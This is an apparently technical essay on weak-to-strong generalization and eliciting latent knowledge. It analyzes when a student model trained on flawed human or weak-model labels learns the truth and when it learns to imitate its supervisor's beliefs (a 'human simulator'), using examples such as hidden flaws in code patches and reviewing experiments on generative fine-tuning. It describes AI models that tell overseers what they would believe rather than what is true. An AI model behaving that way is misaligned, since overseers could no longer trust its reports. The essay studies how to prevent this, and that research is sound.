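true error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α (1 − 1.5c)

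where α now stands for the share of labels that are wrong. With α = 0.2 and c = 0.9, the last term is −0.07. A student that disagrees with 12 percent of the labels is then wrong on at most 5 percent of the examples. Since the true error can't be negative, no robust student can disagree with fewer than 7 percent. The full theorem adds a term for examples where the student is not robust.

Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews. The supervisor was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained sentence model. On negative reviews, measured expansion was 0.85, and the error rate fell from 11 percent for the rule to at most 4 percent for the student across five runs. On positive reviews, expansion was only 0.50, and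 the rule was wrong on 33 percent of reviews and the student on as many as 35 percent. Lang and colleagues also point out that a student that only counted words could copy the rule exactly by giving weight to those two words alone.

Another of their theorems covers examples the supervisor leaves unlabeled, which resembles ELK's assumption that people label only the scenes they understand. If the labels are correct, a robust student that fits them will make few mistakes on unlabeled examples, as long as those have enough labeled neighbors of the same true class. For the theorem to apply to the SmartVault, undetectable thefts would need neighbors among the thefts people can see, and the student would have to give the same answer for both. A human simulator gives different answers, so it isn't robust. The theorem excludes it by assumption and doesn't show that training would avoid it.

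The theorem allows any definition of neighbors, and the choice matters a lot here. If a student groups scenes by how they look to people, an undetectable theft is close to scenes of a safe vault and far from any obvious theft. The expansion condition then fails, and the student can easily be both consistent and wrong.

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) extend this theory in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* by asking where the useful connections come from. They assume that examples contain easy patterns, which both models can use, and hard patterns, which only the student can use. For example, a patch might contain both a call to a function that every engineer knows is dangerous and a subtle memory error. The engineers label the patch correctly because of the function call, and the student can learn from it what the memory error looks like. The student can then recognize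 the error in patches where nothing else is suspicious. In their simulations, students struggled when few examples had both kinds of pattern, and approached their ceiling as the share of such examples increased.

In this model, the supervisor's labels depend only on the easy patterns, so a student could match every label by ignoring the hard ones, as a human simulator would. The proof again uses robustness and expansion to rule out this solution. The student can learn from examples with both patterns that the hard pattern is useful, but these examples don't teach it to prefer the hard pattern when the two conflict.

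### Students with no concept of the supervisor

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, come closest to the log-odds formula. In their framework, a strong model's answers come from a mixture of concepts, such as different personas, and concept k has a weight αₖ. The supervisor demonstrates the right concept, k*, but does so imperfectly. They place some of its examples in the strong model's prompt, let the strong model write new answers, and then train on these. The final error is at most, up to a constant, an ordinary estimation error plus

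Σ (αₖ / αₖ*) e^(−nρ), summed over the wrong concepts,

where n is the number of examples in the prompt and ρ measures how informative each one is. The ratio is the prior odds against the right concept, and the exponential is the evidence.

Here, weak examples favor the true concept because the supervisor's flawed version of it is not on the student's list, which leaves the true concept as the closest match. If the list included the flawed version, that version would fit the labels best, and more examples would make the student more confident in it. Somerstep and colleagues describe their method as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), but they leave out the flawed version, which is what makes ELK hard.

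Their main experiment shows why the omission can be reasonable. They asked a small model, Falcon-7B, to answer questions as a pirate, and it wrongly said that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. GPT-3.5, given other examples of this kind, answered in the same style but correctly named Paul Newman. Falcon-7B's particular gaps in knowledge are not part of the familiar pirate character. This reasoning does not extend to human misconceptions, because language models are trained on a great deal of text by people who hold them.

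Somerstep and colleagues also prove a negative result about training a student directly on weak labels with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the penalty is weak, the student keeps most of the supervisor's bias, and if the penalty is strong, the student keeps most of the original model's bias. When the penalty and the weak labels have equal weight, the student's squared error is at least a quarter of the sum of the two squared biases. A penalty of fixed strength can keep the student's answers correct indefinitely only if it pulls toward the truth, but this one pulls toward the average of the original model's possible answers.

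Awano and Suzuki also give the student no separate concept of the supervisor's beliefs. In their network, each task depends on one direction in the input space, and pretraining has narrowed that direction down to a subspace of s dimensions. Their main theorem shows that the student needs roughly s^(3/2) training steps to align many of its neurons with the right direction. In a simulation with 1,024 input dimensions and a 128-dimensional subspace, the successful neurons reached an alignment of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

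The theorem requires the supervisor's error to be at most around 1/√s, which is 0.09 for 128 dimensions, so a student that copied the supervisor would lose very little. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the student will be more accurate than the supervisor on the task, because the alignment error it can guarantee is never smaller than the supervisor's own. Awano and Suzuki count the student as better because it learns the task while keeping abilities that the specialized supervisor never had. That is useful, but it doesn't show that a student would reject its supervisor's false beliefs.

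### Students that can copy their supervisor exactly

In other results, the student can represent the supervisor perfectly, and it outperforms the supervisor only if something keeps it from copying the supervisor completely. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a shortage of labels can be enough. Their supervisor and student are both linear regressions with p coefficients, trained until they fit their data exactly. The supervisor learns from correct answers with noise added, and the student learns from m examples that the supervisor labels.

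When the number of labels, m, is smaller than the number of supervisor coefficients, p, many solutions fit the labels, and training selects the one with the smallest coefficients. This solution captures only part of the supervisor, and what it misses may contain more noise than useful information. The student learns too little of the task if it has too few labels, but may take on the supervisor's errors if it has too many. Depending on the data, the student can outperform the supervisor over a single range of m, over two separate ranges, or at every m below p. Once m reaches p, only the supervisor's own coefficients fit the labels exactly, so the student becomes a copy. If the student has more features than its supervisor, its size can filter out noise in place of a limit on labels, and more labels may then help.

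Stopping early has a similar effect. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that, in language models without enough of either restriction, larger students did better than smaller supervisors only when training text was limited. With enough text, the student's loss rose again until it matched the supervisor's. The experiments used between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens, so the useful period can be long. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) studies early stopping in a simpler network, where the supervisor is as accurate as its small size allows. The supervisor's errors are therefore all systematic, like a person's misconceptions, although they come from limited capacity rather than false beliefs.

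*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the formal result closest to the idea of salience as a prior, because the student's head start comes from pretraining. The paper represents the truth, the supervisor and the student as directions in a high-dimensional space, and the student can copy its supervisor by pointing the same way. Pretraining finds the direction in which unlabeled inputs vary most, which the proof assumes is close to the truth. A student that starts in a random direction learns almost nothing, even from correct labels.

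Within a certain region around the truth, the average training step pulls the student toward the truth with a strength of at least

μD² − φD

where D is the student's distance from the truth, μ describes how steeply the loss curves and φ limits the distortion from the supervisor's errors. The pull is certain to be positive only while D is greater than φ/μ. Training therefore brings the student closer at first, and then the guarantee runs out.

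This guarantee can establish an improvement only over a supervisor outside the region. A student that copies the supervisor exactly is not pulled in any direction, so a supervisor inside the region must be within φ/μ of the truth. The theorem's long-run limit on the student's squared distance from the truth is more than twice (φ/μ)². In the simulations, students that started with an alignment of at least 0.7 quickly did better than their supervisor, but with prolonged training their error slowly rose back toward the supervisor's level. A student that started at 0.1 never did better than its supervisor.

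Yao and colleagues also trained students from 154 saved stages of the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 stages of OLMo-7B, two open language models. Students from the earliest stages did no better than their supervisor. Students from later stages did better, and the gains then leveled off. A linear probe's accuracy on the pretrained model predicted the student's success better than the model's pretraining loss did. For Pythia on a task about harmless replies, probe accuracy accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in student success. This supports linear readability as a measure of salience, though the probes tested only the intended concept and not what the supervisor believed.

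The proof requires pretraining to point the student toward the truth, but there is no mathematical reason to expect that over pointing it toward the supervisor's beliefs. A student that started exactly at those beliefs would already fit every weak label, so its gradient would be zero and training would not change it.

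## When human belief is as salient as the truth

Generative fine-tuning might make the supervisor's beliefs as easy to find as the truth. A breaker can use this possibility to build a counterexample without tampered cameras or enormous predictors.

### The counterexample

The builder proposes to train the code model first on a large body of text about patches, without any "safe" or "unsafe" labels, and then on the engineers' labels. In the breaker's test case, the extra text leaves the model with two clear concepts, one for whether the patch is safe and one for whether an engineer would think it is safe. Each concept is a direction in the activations, which means that a weighted sum of the activations, with fixed weights, is high when the concept applies.

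The direct translator reads the sum for safety, while the human simulator reads the one for the engineer's opinion. Both use the same number of weights and the same amount of arithmetic, and both directions can appear at the same layer, so penalties on complexity, computation time and late variables are the same for both. A linear probe finds either concept with the same accuracy. Training on clean labels could therefore produce either one, but if the labels contain even a few learnable mistakes, training will produce the simulator.

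The builder can't easily dismiss this case as incoherent, because it only requires a model that predicts both programs and people well, which is what developers are trying to build.

In the log-odds formula, let generative fine-tuning raise the log-prior of T, the truth hypothesis, by a nats, and that of S, the simulation hypothesis, by b nats. Then

new prior log-odds = old prior log-odds + (a − b)

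and only the difference affects the choice between T and S. If both rise by 5 nats, each becomes about 150 times as likely relative to everything else the student might learn, but the odds between them stay the same. If T rises by 5 and S by 3, T gains 2 nats, or a factor of about 7. With a supervisor that is right 80 percent of the time, those 2 nats offset about four labels against a simulator that predicts nearly every label, and about 70 against one that matches only 82 percent. To keep T ahead of the accurate simulator for 10,000 labels, starting from even odds, a would have to exceed b by about 4,900 nats.

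With clean labels, any lead is enough. But if S started 3 nats ahead, a net gain of 2 nats for T still leaves S ahead by 1 nat.

An equal rise in T and S can still make a student look better. Both gain 5 nats relative to cruder rules, such as "a patch is safe if it has a comment", so the student is less likely to learn one of those rules. Its accuracy goes up on patches that engineers judge correctly, but it is no more likely than before to report a flaw that the engineers would miss.

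### Why the belief concept may gain as much or more

The next-token objective rewards any concept that helps predict the text. In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 patches have hidden flaws that every engineer misses. Suppose each patch comes with a review comment that approves it or asks for changes, and with a log from a test run that fails whenever the patch has a flaw. The comments depend only on what the engineers believe, and the logs only on what the code does.

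| Text | Outcomes predicted from whether the patch is safe | Outcomes predicted from whether engineers think it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 review comments | 980 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 test logs | 1,000 | 980 |

If the corpus contains only comments, a model can predict every verdict from the engineers' beliefs, so training rewards only the belief concept. A researcher might not notice, because belief and truth agree on 980 patches, and a probe for safety would seem to improve on those. If the corpus contains only logs, training rewards only the truth concept. With both kinds of text, a model with only one concept would make 20 errors on either the comments or the logs, so training rewards both concepts and each becomes easier to find.

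Real corpora probably lean toward comments, because people write what they believe. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that predicting text leads a model to infer the beliefs and goals of its likely author. To continue a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is", a model has to predict what else a person with this belief would think, even though the belief is false and rare in its training text.

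Andreas also discusses the experiment on online reviews that inspired generative fine-tuning. A network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews developed a single neuron that predicted whether a review was positive with 92 percent accuracy. Andreas interprets this neuron as representing the writer's attitude toward the product. In a sentiment task, the writer's attitude is the right answer, so truth and belief can't differ. But a reviewer can love a badly made pair of trousers, and the neuron tracks the reviewer's attitude rather than the quality of the trousers. The experiment therefore shows that extra training on text can make a belief concept salient, but it provides no evidence that a concept of product quality would become equally salient.

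*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether training favors the truth when texts contradict each other, using small transformers trained from scratch. Each of 5,000 mathematical problems appeared in the training text once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov measured the probability a model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and all the wrong ones the error generator could have produced. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50 percent.

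When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a 59 percent share, while smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, the share was between 43.5 and 48.8 percent at every model size, and closer to 50 percent when both solutions had the same length. In models with up to 3 billion parameters, making the choice of error learnable lowered the share from about 55 percent to about 43 percent. One exception was a consistent rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a derivation. With that rule, the 86-million-parameter model still favored the correct solution, with a 55.6 percent share.

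A widespread human misconception resembles a consistent false rule more than a random error, so these results suggest that next-token training would not filter it out. However, the results concern what a model writes, not how easily a probe could read each concept. The networks also saw no other text that might have conflicted with the false rule, whereas a pretrained model often would have.

A language model may also have a usable belief concept before generative fine-tuning begins. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (2024) describes evidence that simple linear models can distinguish the beliefs of several agents from a language model's intermediate activations. The language model may still use this information poorly. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) tested two models with 7 billion parameters on stories in which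 a character has a false belief. One leaned toward the wrong answer, and the other did little better than guessing. These stories are much simpler than an engineer's judgment of a patch, but the results suggest that a belief concept can be readable from a model's activations before the model's answers reliably reflect it. Further training might then only have to connect that concept to the task.

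### Imitation saliency

Burns and colleagues warn of a version of this problem that they call "imitation saliency". Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so a model trained on human labels might easily learn to imitate the labelers. Imitation was harder for the student models in their experiments because they hadn't been pretrained to predict a weaker model's answers. Larger students even copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues therefore caution that their results may be too optimistic.

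This affects how to interpret the gain from generative fine-tuning. The supervisor was a small language model, and conversations with a chatbot contain little evidence about what such a model would get wrong, so b may have been close to zero. In that case, almost any rise in the salience of the task would have helped. Human belief is a different concept with its own b, and the same conversations contain plenty of evidence about it.

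By the same reasoning, if GPT-4's pretraining text had included a lot of output from the fine-tuned GPT-2 that later supervised it, GPT-4 would already have had a concept of how that supervisor answers. Training on the supervisor's labels should then have taught GPT-4 to mimic its answers, whereas in fact GPT-4 improved on them. People are already in the supervisor's position in this example, because they wrote most of the text that language models learn from. Experiments with supervisors that are easy to imitate can test this prediction directly.

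Burns and colleagues also expect the desired concept to be "natural" or "salient" to the model, so that eliciting it would require little change to the model. This is one of several properties they list that might identify the right generalization without correct labels. But human belief seems just as natural to a model trained on human writing, and the other properties don't clearly exclude it either. For example, the student should disagree with the supervisor's mistakes, but a human simulator would also reject a label that an engineer entered by accident. The student should also be consistent, but people's opinions about code are often consistent even when they are wrong.

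A related concern, "pretraining leakage", could lower a. The students' pretraining text probably contained human answers to many of the test tasks, at least in a slightly different form. If a model knows something that no person does, nobody has written it down. Such a fact can still affect what people write through its effects, but their text will rarely state it in the words of the question.

The forum post *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* raises the same difficulty about an experiment it proposes. A model that has learned English and French separately would answer questions in English about French sentences. People would check its answers about grammar and definitions, and researchers would then test whether it also answered honestly about tone. The main concern is that honest answers about French resemble text from pretraining while convincing nonsense does not,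 so honesty might be easier to learn here than on tasks no human can do. The post suggests using a model that plays StarCraft and has seen no text about the game, since it could not have picked up explanations from people.

### Repairs and replies

The obvious solution is to choose text in which outcomes contradict opinion. The builder collects patches that engineers approved but that later failed, along with each patch's review, crash report and eventual fix. A model that represents only the engineers' first opinion will predict these crash reports badly, so this text should raise a more than b.

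Every crash report records a failure somebody noticed, so training on these reports can also teach a model the concept of what engineers would conclude after an investigation. A reporter that uses this concept is right about every flaw that people eventually find, but calls a patch safe if they would never find its flaw. Test logs have a similar weakness because engineers choose the tests, and a flawed patch passes if nobody thought of the input that triggers the flaw.

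Christiano and colleagues consider a parallel case that uses labels instead of text. A trusted person operates the SmartVault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then labels the scene. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9, while an observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the label wrong. A reporter that simulates someone patient enough to check all 100 gets it right, but would still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody understands. Better information therefore rules out the first simulator but leaves the better-informed one. Giving people AI assistants improves the labels further, but a model may acquire some knowledge through gradient descent with far less computation than it would take to teach that knowledge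 to people.

This reply shows only that the repair fails as a worst-case solution. A company would still gain a lot from a model that predicts the results of an investigation from only an engineer's first impression.

Another fix is to mix authors who disagree, so that no single person's beliefs predict all the text. Andreas built a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles by three types of author. The first type believed one set of statements, the second believed a different set, and the third believed both sets. Andreas then trained a small network on the articles without author labels. Halfway through an article, a linear classifier could identify the author's type from the network's activations with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for one type, 89 percent of the statements it generated fitted that type.

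The network handled the disagreement by inferring who was writing. A student that does this has several belief concepts, and the labels can show it which one fits the supervisor. The toy case is somewhat unfair to the builder, though, because nothing in the encyclopedia made one set of beliefs correct, so the network had no truth to discover. Including test logs alongside the disagreeing reviews would provide some truth to discover.

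The builder could also filter out opinions by deleting reviews and discussions and keeping the code, logs and crash reports. This is the most direct way to keep b low. Some opinions would remain, because a programmer expresses one by naming a function `safe_copy`, and a manager expresses one by merging a patch. A bigger problem is that the filter doesn't change the odds set by pretraining. If pretraining has put S 20 nats ahead of T, and the filtered text raises T by 5 nats and S by nothing, S is still 15 nats ahead.

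Filtering human opinions out of the pretraining text as well would address this, but the model would then predict human writing badly. That violates the ELK report's condition that a solution must not make the model much worse at its original task. The model might also learn too little about what people mean by "safe" to answer the question as they mean it.

Finally, the builder can accept that both concepts are salient and try to tell them apart afterwards. The builder could search the activations for every direction that behaves like truth, for instance by assigning opposite values to a statement and its negation. On questions too hard for any human, the direction for human belief should stay near "don't know", while the direction for the model's own view should give a definite answer. Equal salience would help here, because the search has to find both directions.

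The test works for questions that people know they can't answer, but not when people are confident and wrong, as engineers are about a patch with a well-hidden flaw. Both directions then give definite answers, so confidence doesn't show which one to trust.

### The case for truth

An optimist can reply that truth helps predict many kinds of text, whereas each person's beliefs mainly help predict what that person writes. This argument is good for individual mistakes but weak for shared ones. Suppose 50 engineers review each of the 20 flawed patches, and each flaw fools only one of them. Of the 1,000 reviews, 980 correctly reject the patch, and the simplest way to predict them all is probably to work out whether each patch is safe and then store the 20 exceptions. If every flaw fools all 50 engineers, all 1,000 reviews are wrong, and "what engineers think" is as widely useful as the truth.

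In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) offer evidence that fine-tuning can lead a model to answer truthfully even where misconceptions are common. They propose that truthful authors share features, such as a formal style, and that models learn to represent these authors as a group. When they fine-tuned the model Alpaca on true answers to questions that often attract misconceptions, its share of truthful answers to unrelated questions rose from 39 to 74 percent as judged by an automated system, and from 32 to 58 percent as judged by humans. Fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary trivia questions did not produce a similar gain.

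They then trained small transformers on equations written by four imaginary agents. In one version, two agents were right at least 80 percent of the time on every arithmetic operator, and the other two were right at most 20 percent of the time. A linear probe trained on half the operators could predict whether the model would answer truthfully on the other half. Prediction was harder when each agent was reliable on a different set of operators. So training on authors who disagree can teach a model a general concept of truthfulness, provided the reliable authors are recognizably alike.

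The concept might still track what people believe rather than what is true. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that agrees with what most experts in a field accept, so their tests on real questions can't separate the truth from expert opinion. In the arithmetic version with reliable agents, at least two agents were usually right about every operator, so the agents didn't all share any misconception. A code model that learned to answer like the best reviewers would avoid careless mistakes but still approve the 20 patches that fool them all.

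There is also evidence that a model can learn to express false beliefs while still representing them as false. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures, using 300 in-character answers for each. They then applied a truth probe to false claims the figure would have accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible ether. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, fine-tuning raised the score of these claims by only 0.05. A different kind of fine-tuning, which makes a model broadly malicious, raised the score of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28, so some fine-tuning does alter the model's concept of truth.

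The small shift is only partly reassuring for elicitation. It suggests that a reporter could still read the truth. But a model that answers as Darwin while representing modern science is doing what a human simulator does, and training it took only 300 examples per figure. The claims also ended up at 0.43 on the scale, which implies that they started near 0.38, well above the average falsehood. The probe may therefore respond partly to whether people have found a claim believable. Sturgeon and colleagues allow that it might track something like coherence or likelihood.

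The optimist's best argument is that a model may compute what people believe from what is true. To predict an engineer's verdict, it could first work out whether the patch is safe and then apply a model of the engineer's errors. The simulator would then contain the whole translator plus the error model. If the errors took 20 extra bits to describe, the translator would start about 14 nats ahead. That lead would be enough if the labels were clean. If they came from a supervisor who is right 80 percent of the time, an accurate simulator would erase the lead after about 28 labels.

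In that case, however, generative fine-tuning adds nothing to T's lead. Whatever makes the truth 5 nats easier to find also makes the simulator 5 nats easier to find, because the simulator uses the truth as its first step. So a equals b, or b is larger if the model also learns from the text which errors engineers make.

A model could also predict the engineers' verdict without working out whether the patch is safe. Engineers don't have access to the truth either, so they judge from clues such as a short change, a clear comment and passing tests. A model that predicts their verdict from the same clues computes belief separately from truth. Text that depends on what the code does could then raise a without raising b, so generative fine-tuning has the most potential in this case. But these clues may be much easier to read than a hidden memory error, so the simulator could start with a large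 advantage.

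## Experiments on generative fine-tuning before weak supervision

Generative fine-tuning favors the truth only if a, the gain for the truth hypothesis, exceeds b, the gain for the simulation hypothesis. Both gains depend on the model and the text, so finding out which is larger takes experiments. Burns and colleagues ran the first one in 2023, on a task where training on weak labels alone had worked particularly badly.

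### Reward models for ChatGPT

A reward model scores a chatbot's replies, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot further. OpenAI trained reward models for ChatGPT on comparisons in which a person read a conversation and chose the better of two replies. Burns and colleagues measured only how often a reward model agreed with the person's choice, and did not use its scores to train a chatbot.

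They made each reward model from a base model, which has had no training beyond pretraining, by replacing its output layer with one that gives a single number. For a conversation d and two replies c₁ and c₂, the model's probability that c₂ is better is

σ(M(d, c₂) − M(d, c₁))

where M is the score and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88.

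A small model learned from the human choices in half of the data and then labeled the other half. A larger student model trained on those labels for one epoch. The student usually recovered only about 10 percent of the performance gap, and almost never more than 20 percent, even when it was not much larger than the small model. On standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap.

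Burns and colleagues added a generative fine-tuning stage before training on the weak labels. They paired each conversation with each of its candidate replies and trained the base model to predict this text, without using data on which replies people had preferred. The text included even the worst-ranked replies, so a reply's presence didn't indicate that people had liked it. They then trained the student on the weak labels as before.

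PGR rose by "approximately 10-20%". This must mean percentage points, since a relative gain of that size would lift a PGR of 10 percent only to 11 or 12 percent. Burns and colleagues also tried stopping training when the student did best on correct labels. They call this "cheating", because nobody would have those labels in the situation they want to prepare for, but it shows how much a student loses by learning its supervisor's errors. The two middle figures in the table are the baseline plus the reported gains.

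| Training of the student | Approximate PGR |
|---|---|
| Weak labels only | 10 percent |
| Weak labels, stopped at the best moment | 15 percent |
| Generative fine-tuning, then weak labels | 20 to 30 percent |
| Generative fine-tuning, then weak labels, stopped at the best moment | 30 to 40 percent |

Generative fine-tuning seems to have helped at least as much when training stopped at the best moment as when it didn't, though the figures are rough. This suggests that it improved the student's best performance. If it only delayed the point at which the student starts to copy its supervisor, it would add little when training stopped at the best moment.

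### What the ceiling and the supervisor change

Generative fine-tuning also improved the models trained on correct labels, which Burns and colleagues used as the ceiling. They therefore gave the ceiling model the same fine-tuning. Otherwise, they would have counted some of this general improvement as recovered knowledge.

This adjustment is incomplete. Suppose the supervisor's accuracy is 60 percent, the student's is 61 percent and the ceiling is 70 percent. Suppose also that training on the extra text raises any model's accuracy by 2 points but doesn't make the weak labels any better at bringing out what the student knows.

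| Who gets the extra stage | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 61 | 70 | 10 percent |
| Student and ceiling | 60 | 63 | 72 | 25 percent |
| All three | 62 | 63 | 72 | 10 percent |

With these invented numbers, PGR more than doubles in the second row even though the student is still 9 points below its ceiling. PGR rises only because the student and its ceiling improve while the supervisor does not. The main experiment used the arrangement in the second row, so a uniform improvement could have produced a gain like the one in its results.

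In an appendix, Burns and colleagues report applying generative fine-tuning to the supervisors too. PGR still improved, which a uniform gain would not explain. This check makes the result much more convincing, though it isn't decisive, because a small supervisor may learn less than a large student from the same text.

The gain may also be larger in this experiment than it would be elsewhere. Reward models normally start from a model that has already trained on examples of good replies, but the students without the extra stage started from base models. Some of the gain may come from making up for that missing training.

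The other concern is leakage, which Burns and colleagues acknowledge. The text contained no preference labels, but people or stronger models may have written some of the replies, and a student can learn from those what a good answer looks like. If most came from a capable source, the student might do fairly well by giving high scores to replies that resemble the training text. Burns and colleagues suggest collecting replies only from weaker models but left that for later work.

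### Human preference as the target

This experiment used people's choices as the correct answers, so a student with a PGR of 100 percent would predict human preferences as well as its ceiling does. Suppose a user asks for a program and gets two replies, one tidy and well explained but with a subtle memory error, the other plain but working. If people choose the tidy reply, that choice becomes the correct label, and a student that detected the error and ranked the working program higher would lose accuracy.

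The model could learn to predict which reply is better, which one people prefer, or which one the small supervisor would choose. The experiment counts the second as right and the third as wrong, and it doesn't measure the first. Chatbot conversations contain far more information about people's preferences than about a small model's mistakes, so the extra text favored learning what people prefer over learning what the supervisor would choose.

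That is the most favorable case for generative fine-tuning. The result shows that the extra stage can help a student find a concept that the text supports and the weak labels only roughly indicate. It can't show whether the stage makes truth or human belief more salient, because human opinion was the standard of truth. If people had been the supervisors and the aim had been to find the reply that is actually better, human opinion, which seems to have become more salient, would have competed with the concept the student was meant to learn.

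*Explanation, Debate, Align* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2024) includes generative fine-tuning in a larger set of weak-to-strong methods but adds little evidence about it. Its reward-modeling results repeat the figures of Burns and colleagues, although its description of the tasks covers only language benchmarks and chess. When the methods were removed one at a time, PGR was 0.70 without generative fine-tuning, 0.60 without a loss that rewards confident answers, and 0.55 without a series of intermediate models. The paper gives no score for all the methods together, so the size of each contribution is unknown. If these scores are accurate, removing generative fine-tuning lowered PGR the least, yet the paper names it as one of the two most important components.

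They report that the largest students agreed with their supervisor 79 percent of the time after generative fine-tuning, compared with 87 percent without it. One would hope to see less copying, but these agreement rates don't show how often the student was right when it disagreed.

### Evidence that text makes a concept salient

Burns and colleagues based the extra stage on a network that developed a sentiment neuron while learning to predict Amazon reviews. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found this neuron by training a simple classifier on the network's 4,096 units, with a penalty that pushes most of the classifier's weights to zero. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.3 percent of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9 percent for all 4,096 units. When they fixed the unit at a positive or negative value,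 the network generated correspondingly positive or negative reviews, so the unit affected the network's output as well as reflecting the sentiment of its input.

The classifier needed few labels, which is the result most relevant to priors. On a standard set of sentences from film reviews, it matched some earlier systems with about a dozen labeled examples and beat all of them with a few hundred. If one unit already tracks the answer, the classifier needs only enough labels to identify that unit.

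Radford and colleagues trained a new network only on reviews, for about a month, although Burns and colleagues describe this as fine-tuning an existing model. The result shows that learning to predict reviews can create a concept of sentiment. It is weaker evidence about whether a short extra stage of training can make one concept stand out in a model that already has many.

The benefit was also narrow. The network did not noticeably outperform other methods that learned without labels on tests of whether a sentence is subjective or of opinions in other kinds of text. It did poorly at judging how closely two image captions are related, probably because captions look nothing like product reviews. On restaurant and business reviews, its accuracy leveled off after about ten labels, and using ten thousand times as many added little more than one point. The training text therefore has to resemble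 the task fairly closely, and if a salient concept is slightly wrong for the task, training a simple classifier on more labels does not correct it.

Burns and colleagues measured salience in the weak-to-strong experiments by training linear probes on the final activations of large models, just before the output layer, and averaging the results over several language tasks. Probes trained on correct labels reached 72 percent accuracy on the base model. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels reached 82 percent, so the base model's final activations did not represent the tasks in a fully linear way.

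They then fine-tuned the model on weak labels and trained a new probe on the resulting activations, again with correct labels. This probe reached 78 percent, which closes 60 percent of the gap between the other two figures. It was also noticeably more accurate than the answers of a student trained only on the weak labels. Training on flawed labels had made the truth easier to read from the student's activations than its own answers would suggest. Burns and colleagues compare this to earlier findings that a model can give badly biased answers after biased training but still represent the intended concept well.

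The 78 percent figure comes from training on weak labels without generative fine-tuning, and the tasks were language benchmarks, not reward modeling. For the generative fine-tuning experiment, Burns and colleagues report accuracy and PGR but no probes. They inferred from the student's better performance that the task had become more salient, but general adaptation to chatbot conversations might also explain the improvement.

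The probes also tested only for the truth, not for the supervisor's judgment. Training on weak labels probably made that judgment easier to read as well, since the students often agreed with their supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. The rise from 72 to 78 percent for the truth would not be very reassuring if the accuracy of a probe for the supervisor's answers had risen by 15 points. To estimate a − b, researchers would need to probe for both concepts before and after the extra text.

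The link that Yao and colleagues found between probe accuracy and weak-to-strong success is weaker support for salience than it appears. They also used reward modeling, with replies that people or an AI system had judged for helpfulness or harmlessness. They froze each student's network and trained only a linear output layer on the weak labels, so the student was itself a linear probe. It differed from the probe on correct labels mainly in the labels it learned from, and it would be surprising if the two did not improve together. The results still show that what pretraining puts into the activations matters a great deal, because training on the weak labels could not change those activations.

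### Relying more heavily on an existing prior

Generative fine-tuning changes what is salient to the student. A developer could instead leave the pretrained model as it is and make training depend more on what is already salient. EleutherAI tried several ways of doing this, using labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B to train the larger Llama 3 8B. Ordinary training on the weak labels gave a positive PGR on all 21 language datasets that left room for improvement, and the other methods mostly failed to do better.

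In one experiment, EleutherAI had the student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy of the model on the new labels. If the first student had corrected some of the supervisor's errors, the second would train on cleaner labels and could fit them perfectly without becoming less accurate than the first. EleutherAI did this twice and found no consistent improvement over the original student.

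Another method, the confidence loss that Burns and colleagues introduced, trains the student on a weighted average of the supervisor's label and the student's own current answer, rounded to yes or no. The student can then keep an answer it is sure of even when the supervisor disagrees. In the original experiments, this raised the typical PGR from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent for the largest student with the weakest supervisor. In EleutherAI's smaller models, it beat the standard loss on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average gain was too small and uneven to be statistically convincing. EleutherAI estimates that its models are in a size range where the method also did little in the original experiments. Two other changes to the loss were no better.

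The probe experiments are the most informative about salience. EleutherAI trained simple classifiers, or probes, on the pretrained student's activations, using the supervisor's labels. One probe gives each example the average label of its 50 nearest neighbors, so isolated errors tend to cancel out. EleutherAI used the probes' answers directly, trained new students on those answers, and used the probes to remove the 10 percent of weak labels that looked most suspicious. All three did worse overall than ordinary training, although the probes occasionally did better on individual datasets.

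On most datasets, accuracy fell steadily as the number of neighbors rose above 50. Averaging over more neighbors relies more on the broad structure of the activations and less on individual labels, so it should have helped if the truth were the most prominent thing in those activations. It seems that the most salient features of a pretrained model often have little to do with the task, and that relying on them more heavily then lowers accuracy.

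These failures don't count directly against generative fine-tuning, which tries to fix that problem by first making the task more prominent, but they suggest that it might help less on other tasks. EleutherAI proposes that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about its language tasks, which would leave little for the extra text to reveal. Reward modeling, with a PGR of about 10 percent, left much more room for improvement.

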